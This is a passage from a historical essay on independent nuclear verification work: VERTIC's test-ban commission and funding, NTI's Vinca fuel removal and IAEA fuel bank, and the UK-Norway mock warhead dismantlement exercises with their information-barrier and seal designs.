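Persbo concluded that a global network using only open data could monitor tests above a few kilotons at known test sites. The Lop Nor test was easier to detect because VERTIC was already watching the site and the explosion was large enough for instruments in England to record it. A government that wanted to hide a small test would choose another site.

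Wilkie predicted that if the talks due to open in Geneva in January 1994 produced a complete test ban, VERTIC would deserve much of the credit for reassuring negotiators. The talks produced a treaty in 1996, but it is hard to say what VERTIC added, because negotiators could also draw on the governments' Group of Scientific Experts, which had studied verification since 1976. VERTIC had clearly shown that a few people without secret data could tell the press about a nuclear test before the country that conducted it admitted it.

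### Who paid VERTIC, and for what

Lewis spent much of her time raising money, mainly from charities. In 1993 VERTIC accepted government commissions for particular projects, but it took no government money for salaries or rent. "We never have to need the money, so they have no hold over us," she told Wilkie.

Governments later became much more prominent among its funders. In VERTIC's *Trustees' report and financial statements* (2020), the only supporters the trustees thanked for that year's verification projects were the governments of Norway, Canada, Britain and the United States. The European Union, the United Nations and Norway helped pay for its legal work. The trustees had spent three years seeking a steadier mix of funders and reported that most of the money for the next three years was in place.

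VERTIC remained small. The EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium's *Verification Research, Training and Information Centre* lists seven staff members as of 2018 or later. Because VERTIC had so few staff and most of its projects were tied to a grant, funders had a large say in which questions it studied. In 2019–20 Canada paid for an estimate of North Korea's production of nuclear material, and Britain for work on longer-term approaches to Iran's nuclear program. Norway paid to build knowledge of disarmament verification in Argentina, Brazil, Kazakhstan and South Africa. Each subject suited VERTIC but also matched a concern of the government that paid for the work.

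In the North Korean project, VERTIC's skills complemented those of larger institutes. An American center located North Korea's nuclear facilities in satellite images and assessed them. VERTIC modeled the flow of material through those facilities to estimate how much the country could have produced. A British institute, RUSI, then used probabilities to compare ways of verifying the result. The partners wanted future negotiators to have an estimate they could question, unlike a secret one.

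Publishing was VERTIC's most regular work. Its newsletter, *Trust & Verify*, reached its 163rd issue in 2019. From 2000 VERTIC also published the *Verification Yearbook*, which followed developments across several treaties. A later book series, *Verification and Implementation*, covered the same field. These publications gave diplomats from small countries, whose governments had no verification specialists, a reference to consult.

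VERTIC also helped states write laws. A treaty binds governments, but a prosecutor usually needs a national law before charging someone who makes a banned weapon. The Biological Weapons Convention relies heavily on such laws because it has no inspectorate. VERTIC's lawyers compared a country's existing laws with what the treaty required, pointed out gaps and helped officials draft new provisions. In Southeast Asia, they planned to discuss their recommendations at national and regional workshops. In *VERTIC* (2010), the Indian defense institute IDSA called the group's role in implementing the convention "crucial", though it is difficult to measure how many laws would have passed without the group's help.

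This legal work had a financial advantage for a group that depended on grants. Countries still need laws for years after a treaty enters into force, so demand for lawyers falls less between negotiations than demand for people who study warheads.

VERTIC also brought officials and scientists together. In 2006 it began separate talks with British and Norwegian agencies, which led to the UK-Norway Initiative. From 2014 to 2016, with money from the British Foreign Office, it ran a dialogue between British and Chinese officials and scholars when the two countries had no other exchange of this kind on nuclear matters. The last meeting discussed how China might verify the dismantling of warheads. VERTIC credits the talks with one practical result, which was that the two countries cooperated more on clearing old chemical munitions abandoned in China, especially on safety training.

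### A commission on the test ban

On October 13, 1999, the US Senate rejected the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. Forty-eight senators voted for it and 51 against, short of the two-thirds majority required for approval. Days before the vote, newspapers had reported leaked intelligence claims that Russia had carried out small nuclear tests undetected. In VERTIC's view, senators had little time to examine the verification system, and false claims went unanswered.

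VERTIC responded by setting up the Independent Commission on the Verifiability of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. Trevor Findlay, VERTIC's executive director, chaired the commission and described its work in *Verifiability of the CTBT* (2000). The British and German governments funded it, along with three American philanthropic bodies, including the Ploughshares Fund. According to the John Merck Fund's *Verification Research Training and Information Centre* (2000), one of the three had given VERTIC a grant that January to monitor and report on the building of the treaty's verification system.

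The commission had 14 members from 11 countries. They came from universities, government agencies, nongovernmental groups and the treaty's secretariat in Vienna, and took part as individuals. Nobuyasu Abe, Japan's ambassador in Vienna, joined because he was working to bring the treaty into force. The Royal Society, Britain's academy of sciences, proposed Herbert Huppert of Cambridge University, who was to check the proceedings as an outsider to the field. Findlay regretted that VERTIC had recruited only one woman, Elisabeth Blanc of France, and nobody from a developing country.

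The members had to judge whether the treaty was verifiable in 2000, when its monitoring system was half built, and whether it would be verifiable once the system was complete. VERTIC asked them to consider every source of evidence, including government satellites, commercial images and university seismographs. The Senate debate had focused on alleged faults in the treaty's own network.

That network is the International Monitoring System, which is to have 321 stations and 16 laboratories. *A New Look at the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT)* (Aust, Asada and colleagues, 2008) explains what each of its four technologies does. Three of them detect waves, using 170 seismic stations for waves in the ground, 60 infrasound stations for very low sound in the air, and 11 hydroacoustic stations for sound in the sea. Sound travels so well in deep water that 11 stations are enough to cover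 most of the oceans.

These stations can detect and locate an explosion, but their readings cannot show that it was nuclear. The other 80 stations collect the evidence for that. Each draws air through a paper filter for 24 hours, and a detector measures the gamma rays from the trapped dust. Most are also meant to measure xenon, a gas that can seep out of an underground cavity even when the dust cannot, because it reacts with almost nothing. After the treaty enters into force, its members can also request an on-site inspection.

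The commission started work in August 2000, drafted its report by e-mail, and met only once, in London on October 26 and 27. VERTIC wanted the report out before the American elections in early November. President Clinton had asked General John Shalikashvili, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, to review the treaty, and VERTIC also hoped to influence that review.

All 14 members agreed that the complete system would have a high probability of detecting, locating and identifying any explosion likely to cause concern, though they declined to express that probability as a percentage. They were confident about explosions of one kiloton or more in every environment, and noted that the unfinished network could already do better than that in some regions, particularly central Eurasia.

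They also considered how a country might cheat. It could set off a nuclear device during some other event, or test where nobody could prove who was responsible. The members dismissed both ideas because they could find no credible example of how either would work. They spent more time on decoupling. If a cavity muffled a one-kiloton test as well as the Mississippi salt dome had in 1966, the test might look like an explosion of about 17 tons. But the country would have to dig the cavity secretly, prevent gas from leaking and correctly predict how much the cavity would muffle the blast. The commission thought that a new nuclear power would lack the experience to do this, and that even an advanced one would find it difficult.

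Two years later the National Academies examined the same question for Shalikashvili. They were less dismissive of hiding a test in another event, and took seriously the possibility that a country might conceal one within a large chemical blast at a mine. But the nuclear explosion could make up no more than about a tenth of the total blast, and very large mine blasts are rare enough to attract suspicion. They concluded that no country could confidently hide an underground test above one or two kilotons, which is close to VERTIC's result.

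This agreement matters because there were reasons to doubt the commission's independence. Some members worked for the secretariat that was building the system, Britain and Germany had already ratified the treaty, and the man who praised the report as "sober, balanced" had chaired the commission. The Academies' panel, which had a different sponsor and a classified annex, supported the main finding.

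### Why the finding changed no votes

The treaty bans every nuclear explosion, so a system that is reliable from one kiloton upward could miss smaller tests that break it. How much this matters depends on what a country could learn from those tests. VERTIC's commission assessed only whether the treaty could be verified. In *Technical Issues Related to the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban*, the Academies' panel also assessed what other countries could gain from undetected tests and how that might affect American security. A senator who accepted everything in VERTIC's report could still have voted against the treaty because small tests might go undetected.

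Many senators had other objections. Aust and colleagues list six arguments that Americans traditionally made against the treaty, and only one is that nobody can verify it. Others are that the United States needs tests to develop new weapons and to keep its existing ones reliable. Opponents had been warning for 45 years that other countries would cheat undetected, but the seismologist Lynn Sykes argued in *False and Misleading Claims About Verification During the Senate Debate* (2000) that verifiability had long served as a proxy for larger disagreements. If he was right, better evidence on verification could answer that objection and still not change any senator's vote.

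The treaty's supporters would have needed 19 more votes, and the Senate never voted on it again. Shalikashvili recommended ratification in January 2001, but according to Aust and colleagues, the new Bush administration seems to have essentially ignored his report. President Obama later favored ratification but did not bring the treaty back to the floor. VERTIC's report reached conclusions similar to Shalikashvili's, but there is no sign that it changed his.

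North Korea's first nuclear test, on October 9, 2006, partly confirmed the technical finding. Most estimates put its yield below one kiloton. More than ten of the network's seismic stations detected the explosion, and a station at Yellowknife, in northern Canada, later recorded xenon consistent with its time and place. North Korea had announced the test and was not trying to conceal it, but the result showed that an incomplete network could detect and locate such a small explosion, which skeptics had doubted.

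VERTIC had put together an international panel in a few months and answered a technical question well, but it could not make the Senate ask the question again. NTI started with much more money and a founder who had spent 24 years in the Senate.

### A large pledge and a falling share price

Ted Turner, the founder of CNN, and Sam Nunn, a former Democratic senator from Georgia, started NTI in January 2001. Nunn had chaired the Senate Armed Services Committee, and in 1991 he and Senator Richard Lugar had written the law under which the United States paid to dismantle and secure weapons in the former Soviet Union. NTI was meant to work on the same dangers as a nongovernmental organization, and it also covered biological and chemical weapons.

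Turner pledged $250 million over five years, an average of $50 million a year, or about twenty times the first-year cost of NRDC's seismic project. But much of his wealth was in AOL Time Warner, whose shares lost about four-fifths of their value between January 2001 and the summer of 2002. His payments seem to have fallen behind the pledge, and other donors, including the investor Warren Buffett, became more important. An organization with one main donor is exposed to that donor's financial losses.

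Even the full pledge would have been small compared with public spending. The Pentagon's part of the Nunn–Lugar program alone received about $400 million a year in this period. NTI could not pay to clean up Soviet nuclear material, so it looked for projects where a modest sum would lead governments to spend their own money or use their own authority. Two of these projects became well known, though neither was verification research. One removed bomb material from a reactor site, and the other set up a reserve of reactor fuel.

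### Vinca: paying for what the US government could not

The Vinca Institute, near Belgrade, had a research reactor that had been shut since 1984. The institute had weak security and stored about 48 kilograms of fresh uranium fuel enriched to 80 percent, enough for perhaps two bombs. The United States wanted to send the fuel to Russia, which had supplied it, and Russia agreed to take it.

The Yugoslav authorities were more concerned about the reactor's spent fuel, which was corroding in pools of water at the same site. They wanted help with it before they gave up the fresh fuel, their main bargaining asset. The State Department had money to remove weapons material but no legal authority to spend it on cleaning up nuclear waste.

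NTI offered up to $5 million to deal with the spent fuel and close the reactor. That promise allowed the governments to complete the agreement. The United States paid between $2 million and $3 million for the transport and related work. On August 22, 2002, a convoy under heavy military guard took the fresh fuel to Belgrade's airport, and a plane flew it to Russia.

The private contribution was larger than the American government's, though the government could easily have afforded the $5 million. It lacked permission to spend the money on waste, and getting permission from Congress might have taken years. NTI's donors had set no such limit. Their gift was valuable because everything else was ready. Russia would accept the fuel, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) would assist, and Yugoslavia had stated its terms.

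Beyond the gift, the cleanup took tens of millions of dollars from governments and the IAEA, and the last spent fuel did not leave for Russia until late 2010. The case also embarrassed the US government, which had needed a charity to do what it lacked the power to do itself. In 2004 the Energy Department started a much larger program to remove such fuel from research reactors around the world. Vinca gave advocates of that program a good example, although fear of nuclear terrorism after September 2001 would probably have moved Washington in the same direction anyway.

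### The fuel bank and the conditional gift

Most nuclear power reactors use uranium enriched to less than 5 percent. The plants that enrich it can also produce uranium for bombs, so other countries worry when a state builds one. The state may reply that it cannot depend on foreign suppliers, who could cut it off in a political dispute. Since the early years of nuclear power, diplomats had discussed an international reserve from which such a state could buy fuel as a last resort.

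In September 2006 Nunn announced in Vienna that NTI would give the IAEA $50 million toward a reserve, with Buffett's backing. NTI would contribute the money only if, within two years, the IAEA approved the project and its member states contributed another $100 million in money or uranium.

Under Nunn's terms, the project would receive the private $50 million only after governments had contributed $100 million, so each government's contribution brought the private money closer. An unconditional gift would have let governments wait to see how far $50 million went. The United States gave about $50 million, the European Union promised up to €25 million, the United Arab Emirates gave $10 million and Norway gave $5 million. In March 2009, Kuwait's $10 million took the total past $100 million and released the private money.

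NTI was less firm about the deadline than about the amount. By September 2008 governments had not yet raised the money and the IAEA's board had not approved the plan, so NTI extended the deadline, more than once. Withdrawing the gift would have ended a project that NTI wanted, and governments could see this, which made the deadline hard to enforce.

Raising the money was easier than winning the board's approval, because several developing countries feared that a fuel reserve would be used to justify denying them enrichment plants of their own. The board approved the bank in December 2010, by 28 votes to none with six abstentions. Kazakhstan agreed to host it, and the uranium arrived in 2019, thirteen years after the pledge.

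It is debatable how much of this NTI caused. The IAEA's director general was already calling for international control of fuel supplies, and in 2005 the United States had promised to convert about 17 tons of surplus weapons uranium into a fuel reserve of its own. Governments were clearly interested before Nunn spoke, but they lacked a specific proposal with a price, which the pledge supplied. It is much harder to establish whether the bank has persuaded any country to give up enrichment.

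In both cases, private money went toward a definite goal. At Vinca it covered the one payment an agreement still lacked, and at the IAEA it went toward a stock of uranium with a known cost. Verification research seldom gives donors such a clear goal, since nobody can say how much money would make an information barrier trustworthy.

### NTI turns to verification

In a January 2007 *Wall Street Journal* article, Nunn, former secretaries of state George Shultz and Henry Kissinger, and former secretary of defense William Perry called for a world free of nuclear weapons. They repeated the appeal there a year later. Among other steps, they wanted key states to ratify the test ban treaty. None of the four had a reputation as a radical, and Kissinger had helped to raise the test limit to 150 kilotons in 1974. Aust and colleagues describe a worldwide wave of events, reports and debate that followed.

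NTI and the Hoover Institution, a policy institute at Stanford University, coordinated the four men's work as the Nuclear Security Project. The appeals created a need for verification research because smaller arsenals require a higher standard of proof. Twenty hidden warheads make little difference when two countries keep thousands each, but they give one country a monopoly when both have promised to keep none.

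NTI's first large publication on verification was *Cultivating Confidence* (Hinderstein 2010), a book edited by Corey Hinderstein, an NTI vice president. The ten contributors included former officials and specialists from national laboratories and the IAEA. One of them, Edward Ifft, had also worked on the 2008 test ban study by Aust and colleagues. The field was small enough that the same people worked on projects for several organizations.

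The book went beyond the long-range missiles that existing treaties covered. Its chapters dealt with dismantling warheads, checking that nobody was making new ones, and eliminating short-range nuclear weapons. Others discussed the production of uranium and plutonium, the confidence of non-nuclear-weapon states, and how companies could control trade in specialized materials.

When NTI announced its book *Verification in a World without Nuclear Weapons* (2010), it said the world already knew how to solve many of the technical and political problems involved. Serious problems nevertheless remained unsolved.

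The hardest problem concerned material that states already had. Nobody knew the world's stocks precisely, and a government could hide a small percentage of its stock and still have enough for weapons. In a 1996 history of its plutonium, the US Energy Department reported a difference of 2.8 metric tons between its records and its measured stock. The IAEA treats 8 kilograms as enough for one bomb, so the difference equals about 350 bombs' worth. Most of it probably reflects old measurement errors and material stuck in pipes or lost in waste, but a foreign inspector could not easily distinguish a government with poor records from one with a secret store.

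Civilian nuclear power presented a related problem, because inspectors would have to remain confident that growing stocks of civilian material stayed in peaceful use, including in countries with no previous nuclear industry. NTI expected that the IAEA would have to considerably change its safeguards, the system it uses to check civilian material.

The contributors also wanted governments to reconsider their secrecy rules. Officials had often treated the protection of classified information as closed to discussion, and some of their assumptions were out of date. Until states reassessed what needed protection, engineers could not know how much an inspection device was allowed to reveal. Better instruments would only partly solve the problem of deciding when a state had broken its promise, as the long argument over the Krasnoyarsk radar had shown.

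NTI's general answer was a "system of systems", in which one method makes up for the weakness of another. If a declaration, a satellite search and an inspection each missed half of all violations, and failed independently, together they would miss one in eight. Independence is hard to achieve, however, because a government that hides a store of plutonium well may defeat all three.

Some of the proposed steps did not require a treaty. States could begin by fully accounting for their own weapons and nuclear material while they could still consult people who remembered how the old records were kept. They could prepare civilian plants for complete IAEA safeguards where these did not yet apply. NTI also argued that non-nuclear-weapon states had both responsibilities and an interest in disarmament, so their experts should help design the inspections. In 2012 it began its Verification Pilot Project,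 which included work on baseline declarations.

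## 2007–2015: Britain and Norway rehearse an inspection while VERTIC observes

When NTI called in 2010 for non-nuclear-weapon states to help design inspections, Norway had already been doing so with Britain for three years, in a program called the UK-Norway Initiative. The program was the first in which a nuclear-weapon state worked with a non-nuclear-weapon state on verifying warhead dismantlement. VERTIC helped start it and stayed on as its independent observer.

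### How VERTIC came to be there

At the 2005 NPT review conference, Britain presented several years of verification research by the Atomic Weapons Establishment (AWE), which builds Britain's warheads, and offered to work with other governments. The conference ended without a final document, largely because of divisions over disarmament. The following year, several Norwegian research institutes formed a study group on verification. Late in 2006, VERTIC, the British Ministry of Defence and Norway's radiation protection agency began a technical exchange, which Norway and the United Kingdom (2010) described to the next review conference.

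The Norwegian group began by reviewing the British research. Cliff and colleagues recount in VERTIC's observer report that the group saw signs of "technological opportunism", because the British scientists seemed to have started from the methods they already had instead of asking what inspectors would need. The group also noted that almost everyone who understood information barriers worked for a nuclear-weapon state. Other countries might distrust even a working barrier unless their own scientists had helped to build it. Andreas Persbo, who edited VERTIC's report, had co-written one of the group's two papers.

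Early in 2007 Britain and Norway agreed that they could work together without using classified information. AWE took part for Britain, and Norway contributed four institutes specializing in nuclear energy, defense research, seismology and radiation protection. *NWS and NNWS* (Høibråten, 2011), a talk by a chief scientist at the Norwegian defense institute, states that the British Ministry of Defence and the Norwegian Foreign Ministry paid for the work.

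VERTIC at first supported the Norwegian side. Tom Plant writes in the FIIA study that it became an observer and adviser once the joint research began. The Carnegie Corporation of New York, a private foundation, paid for the report on what VERTIC saw. But VERTIC's other funders in 2010 included the British and Norwegian foreign ministries and the Norwegian radiation agency, one of the institutes VERTIC was observing.

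### An invented treaty and a fake bomb

The partners wanted to rehearse a complete inspection, but Britain could not show Norwegians a real warhead or dismantlement plant without risking a breach of the NPT. They therefore invented two countries, Torland, which had nuclear weapons, and Luvania, which did not. Norwegians played Torland and the British played Luvania, so the people who knew real weapon secrets were the visitors and had no secrets to protect at the site. The exercise took place at a Norwegian nuclear site, which the planners set up to resemble a weapons laboratory, based on a generic model.

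Under a fictional treaty, Torland declared that it would dismantle its last ten Odin bombs and invited Luvania to verify the dismantlement of one. The planners gave Torland a nuclear history that included past tests, and supplied fictional public sources for both teams to study beforehand. The Odin was a mock gravity bomb with a supposed yield of 30 kilotons, and it contained radioactive cobalt-60 in place of plutonium. The inspectors had to track the pit, the bomb's fissile core, to a monitored store.

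Neither team was supposed to cheat, so the exercise could test whether the procedures were workable, but not whether inspectors would catch a country determined to deceive them. Field Test 34, a large American exercise in 1967, had included deliberate evasion.

### December 2008: the familiarization visit

On the first visit, the Luvanian inspectors toured the site, worked out where they would need seals, detectors and people, and negotiated what they could do during the dismantlement. They insisted on two independent safeguards at every point so that if a seal failed, for example, a second record could show what had happened.

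Both teams bargained hard. The inspectors asked to use the information barrier on the bomb outside its container, arguing that otherwise they couldn't be sure what they were measuring. Torland refused because it suspected a ploy, and the inspectors later admitted that they had partly wanted more time to look at the bomb's shape and casing. Torland preferred to agree to things only "in principle", which let it back out if problems came up later.

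The inspectors ended the visit with a draft agreement on how they would monitor the dismantlement, but no evidence yet about the bomb. The draft left out important details. The planners had too little time to arrange another negotiating visit, so they filled the gaps by writing the minutes of an imaginary workshop, which many of the British players later admitted they had not read. When the teams met again, they had to negotiate many details that both had thought settled.

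### June 2009: following the bomb

The second visit lasted about a week. Each morning the teams met in a low-security room, the Inspector Station, where the inspectors could use their own computers. Before entering the high-security area, they handed over phones and watches, showed identification and passed a metal-detector search. They were also supposed to change clothes, but the teams only pretended to do this. Torland issued numbered notepads and checked every note before releasing it. Several inspectors had severe colds, but they could not bring in tissues because these might have picked up traces of material.

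Torland did not let the inspectors watch anyone take the bomb apart, so they had to reason by elimination. First they swept the empty dismantlement area with gamma and neutron detectors for hidden radioactive material. They then sealed the area and checked every person, tool and container going in or out, except the sealed containers that Torland had declared as holding the bomb or its parts. After each stage of the work, the information barrier tested the container that was supposed to hold the pit. The inspectors checked the other containers with ordinary detectors and let one leave only if it showed no radioactivity. If the barrier gave a green light for one container and nothing radioactive had left in another, the pit should still have been in the first.

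The inspectors needed seals that the host could not replace with copies. Torland supplied the seals, and the inspectors added glitter in a clear adhesive, which set in a random pattern that would be very hard to reproduce. The inspectors photographed each seal when they applied it and again when they checked it, then flicked between the two pictures on a screen so that any change in the pattern would stand out.

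This worked well, but the seals caused other problems. Some peeled off painted walls, and the inspectors found vehicles almost impossible to seal. They could not seal tools that Torland had covered to protect secrets, although a cover might have hidden a shielded container for smuggling material out. They also found a disturbed seal. The cameras in the exercise were imaginary, so the planners supplied imaginary footage, which showed an employee who knew nothing about the exercise pulling on a door.

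Torland also lost some control. It had too few staff to escort the inspectors and help with their measurements at the same time. The two teams had agreed that Torland's staff would operate the instruments, but after a misunderstanding the inspectors took all the measurements themselves. With a real warhead, this could have been a serious security failure.

In their final report the inspectors stated with high confidence that the objects Torland had declared as the bomb and its containers had passed through the whole process. They had kept an unbroken chain of custody, and the barrier had given a green light all four times they used it. But Norway and the United Kingdom acknowledged that none of the inspectors' methods could confirm that the object had ever been an Odin bomb. The barrier could show only that the expected radioactive material was present, and Torland could have forged the bomb's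 paperwork.

Some inspectors thought they had started watching too late, which was the initialisation problem again. If they had seen a crew remove the bomb from an aircraft or a military store and had sealed its container there, they would have had better reason to believe it was a weapon, because an air force has little reason to keep dummies among its real bombs unless it is preparing to deceive inspectors.

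VERTIC was more cautious than the inspectors. Cliff and colleagues thought that the team could have only "some confidence" that the warhead had been dismantled, and that Torland's openness had contributed to the inspectors' stronger finding. The joint report called Torland's cooperation exemplary and noted that relations grew friendlier during the week, but a friendly host can still swap a container. Norway and the United Kingdom later drew the same distinction in *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015), which warned that inspectors could mistake trust in their hosts for confidence in the process.

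### December 2010: the British play host

The Norwegian site was not a high-security facility, and the partners thought they had underestimated how much real security and safety rules would restrict inspectors. They held the next exercise at an AWE site in Britain, in a low-security building that AWE's staff set up to resemble part of a weapons plant. The British now played Torland and the Norwegians played Luvania.

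The planners told the British to put security first and to respond to requests without volunteering anything. They expected more conflict and accepted that the inspectors might leave dissatisfied. *Research into Nuclear Disarmament* (2012), from the Norwegian seismological institute NORSAR, describes the visit. The Norwegians arrived with prepared documents and expected a detailed briefing and building plans. They wanted to confirm the site's location by satellite navigation and to know how Torland would transport the bomb. The British refused all of this because the layout of the site was part of its physical protection.

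The British also limited each visit to 75 minutes and four inspectors. They cited rules on explosives and radiation, but they also wanted visits that were easier to control. The teams then discovered that the inspectors had taken the 75 minutes to mean time in the room with the container. The hosts had meant time in the whole building, including changing into protective clothing, which used up much of the visit.

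The Norwegians entered the building and saw the container. Høibråten concluded that foreign inspectors should be able to enter a high-security facility if the procedures are rigorous enough. But the Norwegians could conclude little about what happened there. They had no plans of the building and had to stay on marked walkways, so they could not tell which routes Torland might use to remove material. They could not judge whether someone might defeat the seals or fool the radiation detector, because Torland would not discuss how it had built the container. They left without a suitable plan for future inspections and were unsure how the building fitted into the dismantlement process.

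The two exercises cannot be compared directly, because the teams went through an entire dismantlement in 2009 but rehearsed only a first visit in 2010. Still, the inspectors who reported high confidence were British experts hosted by a cooperative Norwegian team. The Norwegians, who really did come from a non-nuclear-weapon state, learned much less when their host behaved more like a weapons laboratory. Norwegian participants told Plant that this visit was a turning point because they realized that the security problems their British colleagues had described were real.

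The partners concluded from the failure that inspectors would probably need several visits, with detailed discussions well before the first, and that the two sides should define terms such as "facility" in advance. A host might also reconsider what it keeps secret. For example, it could share a building's floor plan with inspectors and change its guards' arrangements to compensate, but it could not compensate for revealing a warhead's design.

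### What the information barrier measured

Britain and Norway designed the information barrier together, and each built one prototype. A germanium detector fed its readings to a separate electronic unit, which lit a green or red lamp and immediately deleted the data.

The 2009 version of the device only looked for cobalt-60. The partners then developed a more demanding test for plutonium, based on two isotopes. Weapon designers prefer plutonium that is high in plutonium-239 and low in plutonium-240, which emits neutrons that can start the chain reaction too early. The software estimated the ratio of the two isotopes from their gamma rays. The exact ratio may be secret, but the device only had to show whether it was above a threshold both sides had agreed on.

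Suppose the threshold is nine parts plutonium-239 to one part plutonium-240. A sample with 94 percent plutonium-239 and 6 percent plutonium-240 has a ratio of nearly 16 and gets a green light. A sample with 92 percent and 8 percent has a ratio of 11.5 and also gets a green light, so the inspectors cannot tell the two apart. Plutonium from a power reactor might contain 60 percent plutonium-239 and 25 percent plutonium-240, a ratio of 2.4, and would get a red light.

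Every measurement has some error, so a sample exactly at the threshold would fail about half the time. Negotiators could avoid false alarms by setting the threshold well below the ratio in any real warhead, but then more material that had never been in a weapon would pass.

In the autumn of 2012 the partners tested the device at Dounreay, a nuclear site in Scotland, on plutonium samples of several hundred grams with different isotope ratios. Inspectors from Euratom, the European nuclear agency, were present. The partners improved the analysis and tested it again in 2014 on internationally recognized standard samples. These tests helped them estimate how often the device gave a wrong result in a laboratory. They had not worked out how to interpret a green light from an unknown object in a real plant, where the host might be trying to fool the detector.

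The device also did not measure how much plutonium was present. An earlier barrier, which the United States, Russia and the IAEA developed between 1996 and 2002, tested for the presence of plutonium, its isotopic composition and a minimum mass. The British and Norwegian researchers had hoped to add a mass test, but noted that it would require the host to declare a mass to test against. Without a mass test, a small piece of weapons-grade plutonium in an otherwise empty box could produce a green light.

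### Trusting equipment that the other side has handled

A host that fears leaks will want to supply the barrier itself. The inspectors then cannot rule out tampering by examining the whole device after the measurement, because the part that processed the data might still hold secret information.

The partners tried to make the equipment easy to check by building it from cheap commercial parts in separate modules. Before a measurement, inspectors could ask for any module to be replaced and take the original away to examine. After the measurement, they could examine every module except the one that had processed the data.

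Cliff and colleagues thought the most workable answer was for the host to make several copies and let the inspectors take some away to check. Suppose there are ten. The inspectors choose one at random to use and take five others apart. If the host has rigged one unit, the inspectors have a one-in-ten chance of using it. Rigging more units makes the inspectors more likely to use a rigged one but also more likely to find one among the five, and the host's chance of cheating undetected never rises above one in ten. This assumes that the inspectors recognize a rigged unit when they open it. The teams tried a simple form of random selection with the seals in December 2010, when the Norwegians took some away to test.

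Software is harder to check than a seal. Programmers usually write code that people can read, and a program called a compiler translates it into machine instructions. Someone could tamper with the translation without changing the original code. The partners therefore wrote the analysis software twice, once in the language Ada and once in assembly code, which is much closer to machine instructions, to see which version was easier to verify.

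VERTIC considered this work incomplete. The detector collects all the secret data before the barrier removes any of it, and the project had not dealt with the connection between the two, where someone could copy or change the signal. In Field Test 34 the hosts had altered measuring equipment, and the inspectors' detection rate was 4 percent. Cliff and colleagues point out that a country that cheated twenty times at that rate would have a 56 percent chance of being caught at least once (1 − 0.96²⁰). The chance is still 4 percent if the country needs to cheat only once.

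### What the observer added

VERTIC could watch the inspections closely because they involved no real secrets. If Britain had been dismantling an actual warhead, an observer without clearance would have had to stay outside with the inspectors, or further away.

It is hard to find much evidence that VERTIC influenced the exercise documents. The joint planning team developed the scenario and procedures while VERTIC observed. The clearest written contribution from someone at VERTIC was Persbo's earlier work on the Norwegian review. That review called for non-nuclear-weapon states to help develop information barriers, and the joint program later did this. But Britain had already offered to cooperate, so it might have accepted the idea without the review.

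Des Browne, who was British defence secretary when the program began, wrote in the preface to VERTIC's report that VERTIC's involvement had greatly enhanced the program's credibility and transparency, though he had an interest in saying so. VERTIC had helped to start the program and received money from both governments, so it was not neutral in the way an auditor is supposed to be. But it published criticisms that its partners had left out, which is better evidence of its independence than Browne's praise.

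The governments' joint paper mentioned that the inspectors could sometimes take measurements without supervision. VERTIC reported that they had taken all of them, contrary to the agreement. It also described how Torland's head of security had bitterly opposed his own team's policy of granting access unless someone could give a reason to refuse. According to VERTIC, one important purpose for Britain was to help non-nuclear-weapon states understand how complicated dismantlement is, and the British regarded workable inspection procedures as a bonus.

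VERTIC's report also compared the exercises with warhead verification studies going back to the 1960s. People in the field had forgotten many of these studies or had never seen them collected in one place. A later government team could use the report to avoid repeating old work.

VERTIC's part in the program then shrank. It had published its report in September 2010, three months before the exercise at the AWE site. The detailed accounts of that exercise come from the participants. The two governments' 2015 paper lists the organizations involved in the program, and VERTIC is not among them.

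### Was it a performance?

In his study for FIIA, Plant made the most serious criticism of British verification research, that the government had designed much of it to be seen. He knew the research firsthand and had given a joint presentation on the information barrier with Høibråten in 2016.

Plant attributes the program partly to party politics. In March 2007, as it was starting, Parliament voted to keep Britain's nuclear weapons and begin work on new submarines to carry them. More than a quarter of the governing Labour Party's members of Parliament voted against their leaders, and the government won with Conservative help. Verification research gave Labour's leaders something to offer the skeptics in their party. In June the foreign secretary, Margaret Beckett, said she wanted Britain to become a "disarmament laboratory". Plant thinks party politics was only part of the explanation, since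 the ministers responsible seem to have been genuinely torn about nuclear weapons.

The budget is stronger evidence. The government spent about £2.2 million on all its arms control verification research in 2010–11 and £2.1 million in 2011–12. In 2018 it expected to spend more than £40 billion on nuclear weapons over ten years, or more than £4 billion a year, so annual spending on the research was well under a tenth of one percent of that. The program funded technical research outside government only through AWE subcontracts, while the United States gave groups of universities about $5 million a year for such work.

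Plant also compares the Norwegian program with Britain's work with the United States, which began in 2000 and which neither government acknowledged until President Obama's second term. British and American scientists measured real warheads and their parts. In 2011 they rehearsed a dismantlement at Burghfield, where Britain assembles its warheads, using a realistic mock-up that contained fissile material. The Norwegian program's early results looked modest by comparison, and Plant concludes that the program's value in its first years lay "in its nature rather than its content".

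This comparison supports only part of the charge. It shows that Britain did its most advanced work outside the public program, but also that Britain was doing serious work. The public program was bound to be less advanced because the NPT limited what Britain could share with Norway, a non-nuclear-weapon state, while a 1958 agreement allowed it to exchange secret nuclear information with the United States.

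The participants' own results are the best evidence that they wanted more than good publicity. Otherwise they would have had little reason to arrange the December 2010 exercise so that the inspectors would probably be frustrated, or to tell an NPT conference that the inspectors had left without a plan. The partners also said that they had not solved the initialisation problem and that the barrier was a research tool, not ready for use. In 2016 they published the barrier's designs, software and performance data online, where other scientists could look for mistakes. British participants said that the Norwegians had challenged their long-held views.

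The program also involved people from many other countries. In December 2011 the partners discussed their findings in London with delegates from twelve non-nuclear-weapon states and the United States. From 2013 they and King's College London ran six inspection exercises for students from universities in Egypt, Germany, Russia, South Africa, Britain and the United States. Researchers varied what the students knew and how the hosts treated them, to study how inspectors gain or lose confidence. Plant credits the program with making such cooperation seem normal. Both governments initially faced questions about whether the program might break the NPT, but larger groups of countries later took up the same work.

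These results show that the research was real, but Plant's deeper complaint was about how Britain intended to use it. Apart from the test ban treaty, Britain was not a party to any nuclear arms control agreement, and it had not said under what conditions it might join one. Plant wrote that British officials were comfortable discussing warhead dismantlement because it seemed very unlikely to happen soon. After the 2010 review conference, Britain announced that it would deploy fewer warheads and reduce its total stockpile, but no foreign inspectors verified the cuts.

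## 2012–2019: an NTI study becomes a partnership of governments

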